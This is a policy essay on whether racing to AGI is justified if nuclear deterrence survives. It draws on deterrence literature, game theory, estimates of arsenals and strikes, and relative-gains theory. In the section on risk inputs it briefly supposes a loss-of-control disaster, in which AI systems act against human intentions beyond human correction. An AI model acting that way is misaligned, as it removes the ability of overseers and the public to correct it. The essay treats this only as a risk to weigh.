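# The case for racing to AGI if nuclear deterrence survives

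## State the argument for racing and find its nuclear premise

The race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a competition between the United States and China, and between the companies that build AI in each country, to develop AGI first. AGI is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Racing means developing AGI as fast as possible to get there before a rival, and accepting less time for safety as a result. A country can be ahead, or want to be, without racing in this sense.

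*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses similar definitions and explains why ASI might follow AGI quickly. AI systems already help engineers build better AI systems, and if each generation speeds up work on the next, progress could keep accelerating in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production, which are slow. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), set a higher bar for AGI, defining it as systems that would outperform the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to ASI. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, published by the policy institute RAND, suspect that nobody may be able to tell when a company has built AGI, in which case competitors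 might not agree on who got there first.

Nuclear weapons matter to the argument for racing because they already limit what a stronger country can do to a weaker one. A state has second-strike capability if it can suffer a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating nuclear strike of its own. Two rivals that both have it are mutually vulnerable, because each can ruin the other and neither can prevent this by attacking first. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that mutual vulnerability played a central part in keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war. A state could end it with a disarming strike, an attack meant to destroy or disable a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them, or with a missile defense good enough to stop the rival's retaliation. A state that could do either against all its nuclear rivals would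 be close to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival.

In late 2026 the United States is ahead in AI. American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build the strongest models. In 2024 the Commission found that the United States led in models and total computing power and, together with like-minded countries, in advanced chips. Chinese models have since improved and spread abroad. On September 10 President Trump put the American lead at about a year, according to Știrile ProTV's *Trump respinge scenariul extincției provocate de AI*, but that is a politician's estimate of a gap that is hard to measure. China's intentions are less clear than its abilities. Rendall and colleagues do not think Beijing yet looks bent on racing to superintelligence, and Xi Jinping said in July that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country",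 as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

### The argument, step by step

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for racing in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. His argument breaks down into eight premises and a conclusion.

1. AGI is near, and ASI could follow it within months or a few years.
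2. China can compete. It can build power stations faster than the United States, make good enough chips, and steal American algorithms or finished models unless the laboratories guard them far better.
3. A lead in ASI becomes a crushing lead in conventional arms and, within a decade, in wealth. Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years with the technology gap in the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition lost 292 dead and Iraq, on his figures, 20,000 to 50,000.
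4. **The nuclear premise:** the same lead would probably let the winner destroy or neutralize a rival's nuclear deterrent before the rival could use it.
5. The winner could therefore dominate every other state.
6. A dictatorship with that power could conquer abroad and make its rule permanent at home, so it matters enormously that a democracy wins.
7. No treaty can call off the contest, because whoever broke it first would gain the decisive advantage.
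8. A comfortable lead is also the safest way through. With two years in hand the leader can stop for six months to check that it controls its systems, and can then offer its rivals a deal. With two months in hand it has no margin.

So the United States and its allies must get to superintelligence first, and by a healthy distance.

Other advocates of winning the race assume much less of this. The Commission, which advises Congress, called on it to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the Commission's top recommendation (The Washington Times, 2024). The plan included multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies and a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority for scarce supplies. The Commission's reasons were first-mover advantage, economic benefits lasting far into the century and the balance of power. It also worried that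 Chinese progress might erode deterrence in the Pacific, but none of its reasoning requires a disarming strike.

Trump's version is shorter. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters on September 13 (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). Three days earlier he had said that losing would leave the country in a very bad position. He has been vague about what the winner wins. At a summit in Manila in November he spoke of growth, jobs, science and medicine, security and values (HeadTopics, *Trump Touts US Lead in Super Intelligence at ASEAN-US Summit in Manila*, 2026). He came closer to a military claim on December 4, when he called the microchip the most powerful weapon in the world, according to Life.ru's *Трамп заявил о превосходстве США над Китаем в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026). By "super intelligence" he means AI in general, not ASI, since he signed an order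 on September 29 that replaced the official term "artificial intelligence" with it (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

### What depends on disarming a rival

Premise 5 fails without premise 4. Goldstein and Salib conclude that if deterrence holds, the winner will not "rule the world". They argue that a United States that lost the race would give up much of its power to police distant regions but could still defend its own territory. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can project power widely and subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stays intact, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it upends the nuclear balance and has its rivals at its mercy. Without premise 4, a winner can hope for at most subnuclear dominance, though that could still be a great deal of power.

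Premise 6 covers two dangers, conquest abroad and permanent rule at home. Conquering a nuclear-armed country becomes far too dangerous if that country can still retaliate, but countries without such protection stay exposed. Permanent rule at home, through mass surveillance and obedient robot police, doesn't depend on nuclear weapons, but it may not be a reason to race either. If China would get the same technology a year or two later, an American win prevents such a regime only if Washington uses its lead to stop it, and a surviving Chinese arsenal makes that much harder.

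Premise 7 depends on premise 4 more than it first appears to. Aschenbrenner explains why in a note on arms control in the 1980s. The superpowers could cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building more would still have faced ruin. He thinks agreements fail when cheating brings an overwhelming advantage. By that test, an AI treaty looks more feasible if no amount of cheating can disarm the other side. It might still fail, because a large economic or conventional military gain could also tempt a side to cheat, and AI is harder to count than warheads. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, rates him better on computing and energy trends than on political coalitions, and premise 7 is largely a forecast about politics. Trump rejects limits without appealing to disarming strikes. He told Asian and Pacific leaders in November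 that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) gave his reason as the fear of being held back against China.

In premise 8, the deal depends on nuclear weapons but the safety margin does not. Aschenbrenner expects rivals to sign the deal because they will know they have lost, but a government that can still destroy its opponent's cities has not lost in that sense.

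Racing could be wrong even if premise 4 is true. Hendrycks and colleagues take the possibility of a strategic monopoly seriously and infer that rivals would sabotage any project that came close to one. Goldstein and Salib think AI able to defeat deterrence would be a grave danger whoever built it.

### Three meanings of "deterrence survives"

In the most reassuring case, arsenals stay fully secure and governments know it. Goldstein and Salib give some reasons to expect this, though they don't claim to be sure. Warheads rely on simple, old technology, the United States divides its weapons among land-based missiles, bombers and submarines, and the physics of sound in seawater limits how well anyone can hear a submarine.

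Arsenals might instead be partly exposed, with an attacker able to find many of the launchers but not all. Deterrence would then depend on the weapons that survive. If a state with 300 warheads expected to lose 280 of them, the remaining 20 could still destroy 20 cities, and it is hard to imagine a government accepting that for any gain. But a state that expects to lose most of its weapons in the first hour also has a reason to fire early, so a threat that deters attack in calm times can be dangerous in a crisis.

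The last possibility is that arsenals are secure but leaders fear they are not. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quicker to launch. As Goldstein and Salib describe, governments might also respond by giving more people the authority to launch, or by building "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone stops them. Either step protects the deterrent but makes an accidental or rogue launch more likely. A government that wrongly believes its rival's AI could disarm it will also race as if premise 4 were true.

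### Four ideas from decision and game theory

To find the *expected value* of a choice, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. Suppose a state values a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 0 and an AI disaster at −1. Suppose also that racing raises its chance of winning from 40 to 60 percent, and raises the chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster from 10 to 20 percent. These numbers, like all those below, are invented for illustration.

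| Outcome | Worth | Chance if the state races | Chance if it takes more care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe win | 1 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Safe loss | 0 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Disaster | −1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| **Expected value** | | **0.28** | **0.26** |

Racing comes out slightly ahead. But a safe loss is worth 0 only to a state that expects to lose everything by coming second. A state that expects to keep its territory and its deterrent might value a safe loss at 0.5, and then racing scores 0.44 and care scores 0.53.

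An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no side can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two states want a crisis hotline, and each must buy equipment of type A or type B. The types don't work together, and A is better. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to the state choosing the row, and the second is the other state's.

| | Other buys A | Other buys B |
|---|---|---|
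| **Buy A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Buy B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

It is an equilibrium for both states to buy A, and also for both to buy B. If they have settled on B, both would prefer the A equilibrium, but neither can reach it by switching alone.

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
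|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Race** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, racing yields 4 instead of 3. If the rival races, racing yields 2 instead of 1. So both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

In a *trust game*, each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself, but fears being exploited.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
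|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Race** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here both sides holding back is an equilibrium, and so is both racing. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back has an expected value of 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and racing has an expected value of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half.

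Racing against a rival that holds back beats mutual restraint in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a trust game. Premise 7 amounts to the claim that racing against such a rival is far better, because the racer wins the world. If the racer can't disarm its rival, that payoff shrinks, perhaps enough to turn the dilemma into a trust game. Reassurance and inspection can then be enough, whereas a one-off prisoner's dilemma needs some penalty for defecting.

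### What the reader has to judge

Five quantities decide whether racing makes sense.

- The prize is everything a state gains by reaching AGI first rather than second. Its size appears below as W, the gap between winning and losing a race in which no disaster occurs, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (winner takes all). In the example above W was 1 at first and then 0.5.
- The length of the lead. An advantage that a rival can copy within months is worth less than one that lasts a decade, unless the winner can do something irreversible in the meantime.
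- The risk of disaster, which has two parts. The safety level, s, is the probability that the winner's AI causes no disaster, and C is the cost of a disaster measured against a safe win worth 1. The disaster that matters most here is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways humans can no longer correct.
- The chance that deterrence fails, q, is the probability that AI does destroy a rival's second-strike capability. Premise 4 is in effect the claim that q is high for a state that falls a year or two behind.
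- The alternatives. Racing may look good next to standing still and poor next to shared safety standards, negotiated limits or slower development, so the answer also depends on whether a rival would go along with any of those. The signs in late 2026 are mixed: The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the refusal in its headline alongside progress at his summit with Xi.

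## Work out what a leader could do to a rival that can still retaliate

Suppose one state reaches AGI a year or two ahead of its rival and turns the lead into better weapons and a larger economy, but still cannot stop the rival from destroying some of its cities. What it can do to the rival then depends mostly on how much the rival would lose by giving in. Others will believe a government's threat to fire its nuclear weapons if it faces conquest, because it has little left to lose, but few would believe the same threat over a tariff or the loss of a distant reef, when it has almost everything to lose by firing.

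| Use of the lead | If the rival can still retaliate |
|---|---|
| Disarming strike | Blocked, unless the leader accepts losing some cities |
| Conquest | Blocked |
| Forced change of regime | Blocked by invasion, riskier by subversion |
| Ultimatum | Blocked over vital interests, riskier over lesser ones |
| Conventional war | Open in many third countries, riskier the closer it comes to the rival's territory or regime |
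| Cyberattack | Open against ordinary targets, riskier near nuclear forces and their command |
| Economic pressure | Open, but weak against vital interests |

"Blocked" means that a leader who values his own cities would not try it. Nothing physically prevents the attempt.

### A strike that destroys 95 percent

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads. A strike that destroyed 95 percent of them would leave 31. If the surviving warheads were divided among weapons in the same proportions as the whole force, about 20 would be for intercontinental missiles, 4 for submarines and 5 for the DF-26, a missile whose 4,000-kilometre range is too short to reach the American mainland. The last couple would be for bombers or missiles not yet in service.

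Most of China's intercontinental warheads have a yield of about 425 kilotons, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the yield, so each warhead could flatten about nine times as much ground as the Hiroshima bomb did, or nearly twice the area of Manhattan. Twenty warheads could cause that much destruction in each of twenty American cities.

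Russia would have more left. Its stockpile is about 4,400 warheads, of which about 1,796 are strategic warheads on missiles or at bomber bases, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*. If 5 percent survived, that would be 220 warheads from the stockpile, or 90 from the deployed strategic force. But many warheads would survive or be lost together. Each of Russia's newest submarines has 16 missiles, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists six 100-kiloton warheads per missile, or 96 per submarine. An attacker who missed only one of these submarines would have destroyed about 95 percent of the deployed strategic force.

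Destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons is much harder than destroying 95 percent of them. China has about 132 launchers for road-mobile intercontinental missiles. If AI let an attacker find and destroy each launcher with a probability of 99 percent, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 132 would be 0.99 to the power of 132, or about 27 percent. At 99.9 percent per launcher, it would be 88 percent, before counting silos, submarines and bombers. If the failures share a cause, such as a flaw in the software that tells launchers from decoys, the chance of destroying every launcher rises, but so does the chance of missing dozens at once.

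China's peacetime practice weakens this example somewhat. It keeps nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers, so a surprise attack on the storage sites could destroy more warheads than the arithmetic implies. Kristensen and colleagues reply that an attack would probably follow a period of tension, which would give China time to bring warheads and missiles together, and that some launchers hidden in mountain tunnels would survive. It is disputed whether this would hold against a much stronger AI power. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a large lead could change that.

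### Whether 31 is much better than 620

American planners have long cared about *damage limitation*, which means destroying as many enemy weapons as possible so that fewer land at home. In *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, Glaser and Fetter (2016) argued that the United States should give it up against China because it was technologically infeasible, would not help deterrence, and would likely raise tension and the risk of escalation in a crisis. Green and Long replied that damage limitation was far more technically plausible than Glaser and Fetter claimed, even in a long arms race, and could make a vital contribution to American strategy. A commentary in War on the Rocks sides with Glaser and Fetter and extends their argument to Russia.

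Strategists measure this kind of damage in *equivalent megatons*, the number of warheads multiplied by the two-thirds power of each warhead's yield in megatons. China's intercontinental missiles could deliver more than 200 equivalent megatons today, and the 20 surviving warheads in the example could deliver about 11. One framing of the disagreement puts the range where reasonable people differ between 10 medium-yield warheads and 40 equivalent megatons on American cities. So a strike that destroyed 95 percent would reduce China's retaliation to within that range, but not below it.

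Even if Green and Long are right here, the argument for racing still fails. Losing 20 cities is far better than losing everything, and a government that expected to lose only 20 might stand firmer in a crisis over Taiwan. But racing for a decisive strategic advantage only makes sense if the leader could use it with almost no harm to itself.

### Would a leader gamble?

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that any leader would strike even with very good odds. They gave their reasons in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. To know where every weapon is, an attacker must also know that it has identified every decoy. It can't rehearse the strike, because a rehearsal against the real targets would look like the beginning of an attack. Lalwani imagines advisers telling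 a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and asks whether he would believe it. He would then have to launch hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief. Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what a nuclear war looks like, while the harm from living beside a rival with better AI is vague.

Let *p* be the chance that a strike destroys all the rival's weapons, *G* the gain from success compared with not striking, and *L* the loss if some weapons survive. Striking is worthwhile when *pG* is larger than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means that *p* must exceed *L*/(*G* + *L*). If retaliation would be 20 times as bad as success would be good, *p* has to be above 95 percent. If it would be 100 times as bad, *p* has to be above 99 percent. A state that leads in AI already benefits from its lead and could wait, which reduces *G*.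 The calculation changes if the leader expects to lose its advantage soon, or expects the other side to fire first. James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), considers a premeditated strike unlikely and worries more about mutual fear in a crisis.

Winter-Levy points out that only the United States had nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, and that it did not use them against the Soviet Union. He argues that American leaders doubted the public would tolerate a preventive attack, did not want another war, and did not want to look like the aggressor.

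American restraint during the nuclear monopoly is limited evidence, because Washington could not have won quickly. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found in declassified records that the American stockpile held 9 bombs in the middle of 1946 and 50 in the middle of 1948. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon concluded that the planned atomic offensive would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not by itself force a surrender. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. Some of the restraint therefore came from ordinary deterrence by that army, and those years can't show what a president would do with a strike he thought would work.

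The American nuclear monopoly did not make the Soviet Union obey, though advocates of racing often assume that a monopoly on a decisive technology brings obedience. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, when only the United States had the bomb. Washington sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a signal, but he kept up the blockade for almost another year, until an airlift had made it pointless. He also tightened his control of Eastern Europe.

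### Conquest, regimes and ultimatums

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side wins. He compares conflict between two states that can both retaliate to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 percent of America's, but its nuclear weapons keep it fairly safe from invasion. In the past, a state that small would have needed a great power to protect it.

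AGI does not obviously change this. Drone swarms might destroy an army in days, but the defeated government could still destroy some of the attacker's cities and would have nothing left to save by holding back. Deterrence also protects a regime against removal by force, since its leaders value their own survival far more than anyone else values their departure. Killing them first would not make the attacker safe either, because they can arrange retaliation in advance. British submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister may have ordered it, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make it possible even if the country's leaders were killed.

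Subversion is harder to deter. If a leading state used AI to flood a rival with propaganda or to organise its dissidents, the rival might not be sure who was responsible, and no single act would justify a nuclear threat. Fearon considers it fanciful that AGI could win whole populations over to the views of whoever controls it, and expects more distrust and division instead. That would hurt a rival without giving the leader control.

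An ultimatum is the least destructive way to use a lead, since no one has to fight if the target gives in. Two statistical studies in the same 2013 issue of *International Organization* reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether nuclear advantages help.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, examined 210 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded a change from another and backed the demand with force. States with nuclear weapons got their way about 20 percent of the time, and states without them about 32 percent. After adjusting for other differences between the cases, Sechser and Fuhrmann concluded that nuclear states were no more likely to succeed, though the raw gap doesn't show that nuclear weapons made threats less effective. They reason that a threat works best when the state making it could take what it wants by force,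 or could carry out the threat without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing territory, and using one would badly damage the attacker's reputation and might provoke retaliation.

Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* examines 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001, including Cuba in 1962 and Kargil in 1999. It counts each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, for 52 observations. The side with more warheads achieved its basic goals 54 percent of the time, and the side with fewer did so 15 percent of the time. Kroenig's explanation is that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept more risk of one.

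The studies measure different things, so both could be right. Sechser and Fuhrmann count demands to change the status quo, many of them against countries without nuclear weapons. Kroenig counts any success in a nuclear crisis, including successful defence. Sechser and Fuhrmann could understate the effect of nuclear threats if states issue threats mainly when they expect resistance. Kroenig's data cover only 20 crises, most of them involving the United States, and his 52 entries provide less information than 52 separate cases would because each pair of states appears twice.

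Kroenig's result is the more encouraging of the two for a state thinking about racing, but even there the stronger side failed nearly half the time. He measured an advantage in warheads, so an AI lead that did not change the nuclear balance would have to work through some other channel, such as better conventional forces or better intelligence about the opponent's weapons. No nuclear-armed state in either study gave up its independence because of a threat.

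### Conventional war, cyberattack and economic pressure

A lead would matter most in lesser uses of force. Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear powers conventionally neither use nor threaten nuclear weapons in proxy wars, so the side with the stronger conventional forces can generally expect to win. An AGI power might therefore start many more of these wars. Fearon accepts a similar point about marginal territory, citing Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it take Nagorno-Karabakh. He also expects AI to favour defenders on the whole, because attackers have to cross open ground and better sensors would expose them, but he says this is a guess.

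Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, so it could be conquered in a way that China or the United States could not. But a victory for either side could frighten the loser into using nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues quote the Pentagon's judgment that Beijing would probably consider using them first if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. China's declared policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, and Kristensen and colleagues see little evidence that it has departed from this. Even with a decisive conventional advantage, an American commander would have to worry that defeating China too thoroughly could lead it to use nuclear weapons.

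Russia's 2024 doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons in response to conventional aggression that creates a critical threat to its sovereignty or territorial integrity. It also allows nuclear use if Russia has reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross its border. Large drone attacks are among the most likely military uses of advanced AI, and a leader who sent swarms into Russia would risk meeting this second condition.

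A leader could also provoke nuclear retaliation by accident. The DF-26 can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and the Bulletin's estimate assumes that roughly a third of its 300 launchers have a nuclear role. If the leader destroyed DF-26 brigades to protect American ships, it could also destroy part of China's nuclear deterrent. Chinese officials have said privately in the past that they reserve the right to respond with nuclear weapons if conventional weapons hit their nuclear forces.

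The same problem limits cyberattacks. A leader could probably disrupt power grids, banks or logistics without much risk of nuclear retaliation, as long as the damage stayed limited. Military command networks are more dangerous targets. Russia's doctrine allows nuclear use in response to actions against critical infrastructure that would disrupt its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon thinks China might treat an attack on its nuclear command in much the same way. Even an intrusion meant only to gather information could look like preparation for a disarming strike.

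Economic pressure carries the least nuclear risk but has a poor record on the most important issues. Winter-Levy puts the American economy at about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Washington has limited leverage over issues that Moscow considers vital. By his figures, the combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but the two countries have had little influence on its behaviour on nuclear weapons. Sanctions might work better if the leader controlled AI that every other economy needed, but there is no precedent for this. A leader would have more success over tariffs and market access, where its rival could make concessions without endangering itself.

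### Did nuclear weapons change everything?

These judgments draw on an old debate over the *nuclear revolution*, the idea that nuclear weapons transformed international politics because no defence can protect a society from them. Robert Jervis made the fullest case for it in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). He argued that under mutual vulnerability neither side can win a war against the other, the number of weapons each side has is a poor guide to who will prevail, and both sides have strong reasons to leave each other's vital interests alone. Kenneth Waltz went further, arguing that small arsenals are enough because even a low chance of losing a few cities deters an attacker.

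The Cold War fits this view poorly, because the superpowers competed hard for decades after each had more than enough weapons to retaliate. Both kept looking for ways to escape mutual vulnerability. Jervis blamed confused thinking, and titled an earlier book *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984).

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), think the leaders had good reasons. A secure arsenal is hard to build, and an opponent with better sensors and more accurate missiles may make it vulnerable again. A threat of nuclear war is also less believable in response to a conventional attack than to a nuclear one, so states with nuclear weapons still need armies, allies and territory. Mother Jones (2006) reported on their model of an American first strike, in which the strike destroyed the entire Russian arsenal even though they had assumed that American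 weapons would perform worse than expected. The model is far from a plan that a president would approve, but it shows that they already did not regard Russia's deterrent as inherently secure.

The two camps disagree mainly about actions short of conquest. Lieber and Press do not claim that a state could safely invade a rival whose arsenal it could not destroy. If Jervis and Waltz are right, the outcomes of the limited wars and ultimatums in the middle of the table depend mostly on which side cares more, and an AI lead adds little. If Lieber and Press are right, the lead adds a good deal, and the rival must keep spending to make sure its arsenal survives. The Cold War record favours Lieber and Press on how governments behave but Jervis on the results, since neither superpower turned its advantages into control over the other.

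### "Cannot conquer" is not "gains nothing"

An AI lead could still be worth having if nuclear deterrence survives. Fearon writes that even massive economic growth from AGI would bring no meaningful military advantage over a nuclear-armed adversary, but he limits the claim to taking territory by force. Only nine states have nuclear weapons. The rest depend on their own forces, on distance or on an ally's promise to fight for them, and a rival's AI lead could weaken all of these without reducing any state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Japan could find American protection less convincing, and the Philippines could lose reefs that no American president would risk a nuclear strike on Los Angeles to recover.

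A state that sets W, the gap between winning and losing, at 0 because nobody can conquer it would refuse to race even if racing added almost no danger. Suppose W is really 0.3, an invented figure, and racing raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Racing is then worth about 0.06 before accounting for any added risk of disaster. That is much less than the 0.2 it would be worth if the winner took everything (W = 1), but it could still justify racing if the added risk were small.

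## Decide how much relative position still matters

A state that nobody can conquer might seem free to judge AI by what it does for its own people, even if a rival gains more. Scholars of international politics debated a general version of this question in the 1980s and 1990s. A state's *absolute gain* is how much it gains, and its *relative gain* is how much it gains compared with a rival. If relative gains stop mattering once both sides can retaliate, much of the reward for being first to AGI disappears.

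### Why a state might refuse a good deal

Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that relative gains matter to states. No world government protects states from each other, so a state has to worry that a partner that gains more from a deal now will be a stronger enemy later. Grieco concluded that a state will turn down a deal that favours its partner, even one that offers the state "large absolute gains".

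Grieco also wrote this as a formula. A state values a deal at *a* − *k*(*b* − *a*), where *a* is its own gain, *b* is its partner's gain and *k* measures how much it minds a gap between them. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, tried the formula on a deal worth 25 units to one state and 60 to the other. If *k* is 0.7, the state gaining 25 values the deal at 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 and accepts. If *k* is 0.8, it values the deal at −3 and refuses. So the formula allows some deals that Grieco's prose rules out.

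Lieshout also objected that Grieco overlooked what happens without a deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy would join an alliance that helped its partner far more than itself. Uncontrolled AI could pose a similar threat. An AI safety agreement that favors China could still be worth signing for the United States if the alternative is a much higher chance of disaster for both countries.

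Grieco thought *k* was always above zero, even between allies. His formula doesn't explain why *k* is high in some relationships and low in others, which is the question that matters for AI.

### What makes a rival's gain dangerous

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face. The states in his model want as much as possible for themselves and don't mind a gap in itself. They worry about a rival's larger gain only when the rival could later use it to win by force. His game is about trade, and the version below is simpler and uses invented numbers.

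States A and B each start with 10 units of wealth. A deal would raise A to 12 and B to 18. After the deal, either state can attack the other. The winner takes everything both states own, and each side pays the cost of the war. Two equally rich states would each have an even chance of winning, but after the deal B would win three times in four.

| | No deal, war costs 2 | Deal, war costs 2 | Deal, war costs 10 |
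|---|---|---|---|
| A's wealth in peace | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| B's wealth in peace | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| A's expected wealth if B attacks | 8 | 5.5 | −2.5 |
| B's expected wealth if B attacks | 8 | 20.5 | 12.5 |
| **Does B attack?** | No | Yes | No |

If war costs 2, B attacks after the deal, because 0.75 × 30 − 2 is 20.5, which is more than 18. A foresees this and refuses the deal, keeping its 10 instead of getting 5.5. If war costs 10, B does better at peace, so A accepts and gets 12, though it wants the same thing in both cases. The deal becomes safe for A once war costs more than 4.5, because B then no longer gains by attacking.

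B might not have to fight. If war costs 2, A would give up wealth until it had 5.5 left rather than fight, and B would reject any settlement that left A with more than 9.5. Any settlement both would accept leaves A poorer than when it started, so A still refuses.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post by a teacher of international relations, concludes from a later article by Powell that states' concern about relative gains depends on how threatening their surroundings are, though realists had treated it as a fixed trait.

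### Raise the cost to nuclear levels

Now suppose war costs each side 100. Even if the deal made B certain to win, attacking would leave it with 30 − 100, or −70. No likely gap in wealth would make an attack worthwhile, so A can accept any deal that makes it richer. If every war between the United States and China were sure to become nuclear, neither would have a military reason to worry about the other gaining more.

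But a war over a third country might stay conventional. A lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare gives the standard way to work out what a stronger army can extract. Let the disputed thing be worth 1, *p* be the leader's chance of winning a war over it, and *c* be each side's losses from the war. Both sides would rather accept any split that gives the leader between *p* − *c* and *p* + *c* than fight.

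Suppose the two sides now split what they are disputing equally, *c* is 0.05, and AI raises the leader's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.7. The peaceful range moves from 0.45–0.55 to 0.65–0.75. The old split is outside the new range, so the leader can credibly demand at least 0.15 more.

Next suppose that a nuclear war would cost each side 5, and that a conventional war has some chance of becoming nuclear. At a 1 percent chance, each side's expected cost rises to 0.10, and the leader can still demand at least 0.10 more. At 3 percent, the cost reaches 0.20, the range becomes 0.5–0.9, and the old split is just inside it. Above 3 percent, the leader can't credibly threaten to fight, even with its better army.

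Relative gains still matter militarily only in disputes that carry no real risk of nuclear war. When the stakes are small, a lower risk of nuclear war is enough to deter a challenger, because such a war would be so much worse than losing the dispute. But few would believe that a quarrel over a distant reef could lead to one.

Survival also makes cooperation easier to enforce. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma can sustain cooperation if they expect to meet again, because each can punish the other later. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* notes that this stops working if one player can eliminate the other. A secure nuclear arsenal prevents that, so both sides will have to deal with each other again.

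### The number of rivals and the risk of cheating

Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states but matter much less when several compete. Imagine a deal that gives the United States 2 and China 3. If the United States competes only with China, it falls behind by 1. If it also competes with Russia, India and the European Union, which get nothing, it falls 1 behind China but moves 2 ahead of each of the others. Having more competitors does little to reduce the problem for AI, because only the United States and China build leading models, which is close to Snidal's two-state case.

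Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the situation isn't already a prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game described earlier, mutual restraint yields 4, and racing against a rival that holds back yields 3 while the rival gets 1. Under Grieco's formula, racing in that case is worth 3 + 2*k*, which beats restraint only if *k* is above 0.5. Above that level, the government's own concern about relative position turns the trust game into a prisoner's dilemma.

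Charles Glaser, who with Steve Fetter argued against damage limitation, asked when a state that wants only security should choose arms control over an arms race. *Realists as Optimists* (1994) answers by comparing the risks of each. Racing can leave a state less safe even if it keeps up, because both sides may end up with weapons that reward striking first and the rival may see the build-up as a sign of aggression. Arms control is risky if the rival can cheat and gain a dangerous lead before anyone notices. A state can accept that risk if its arsenal would remain effective despite the cheating.

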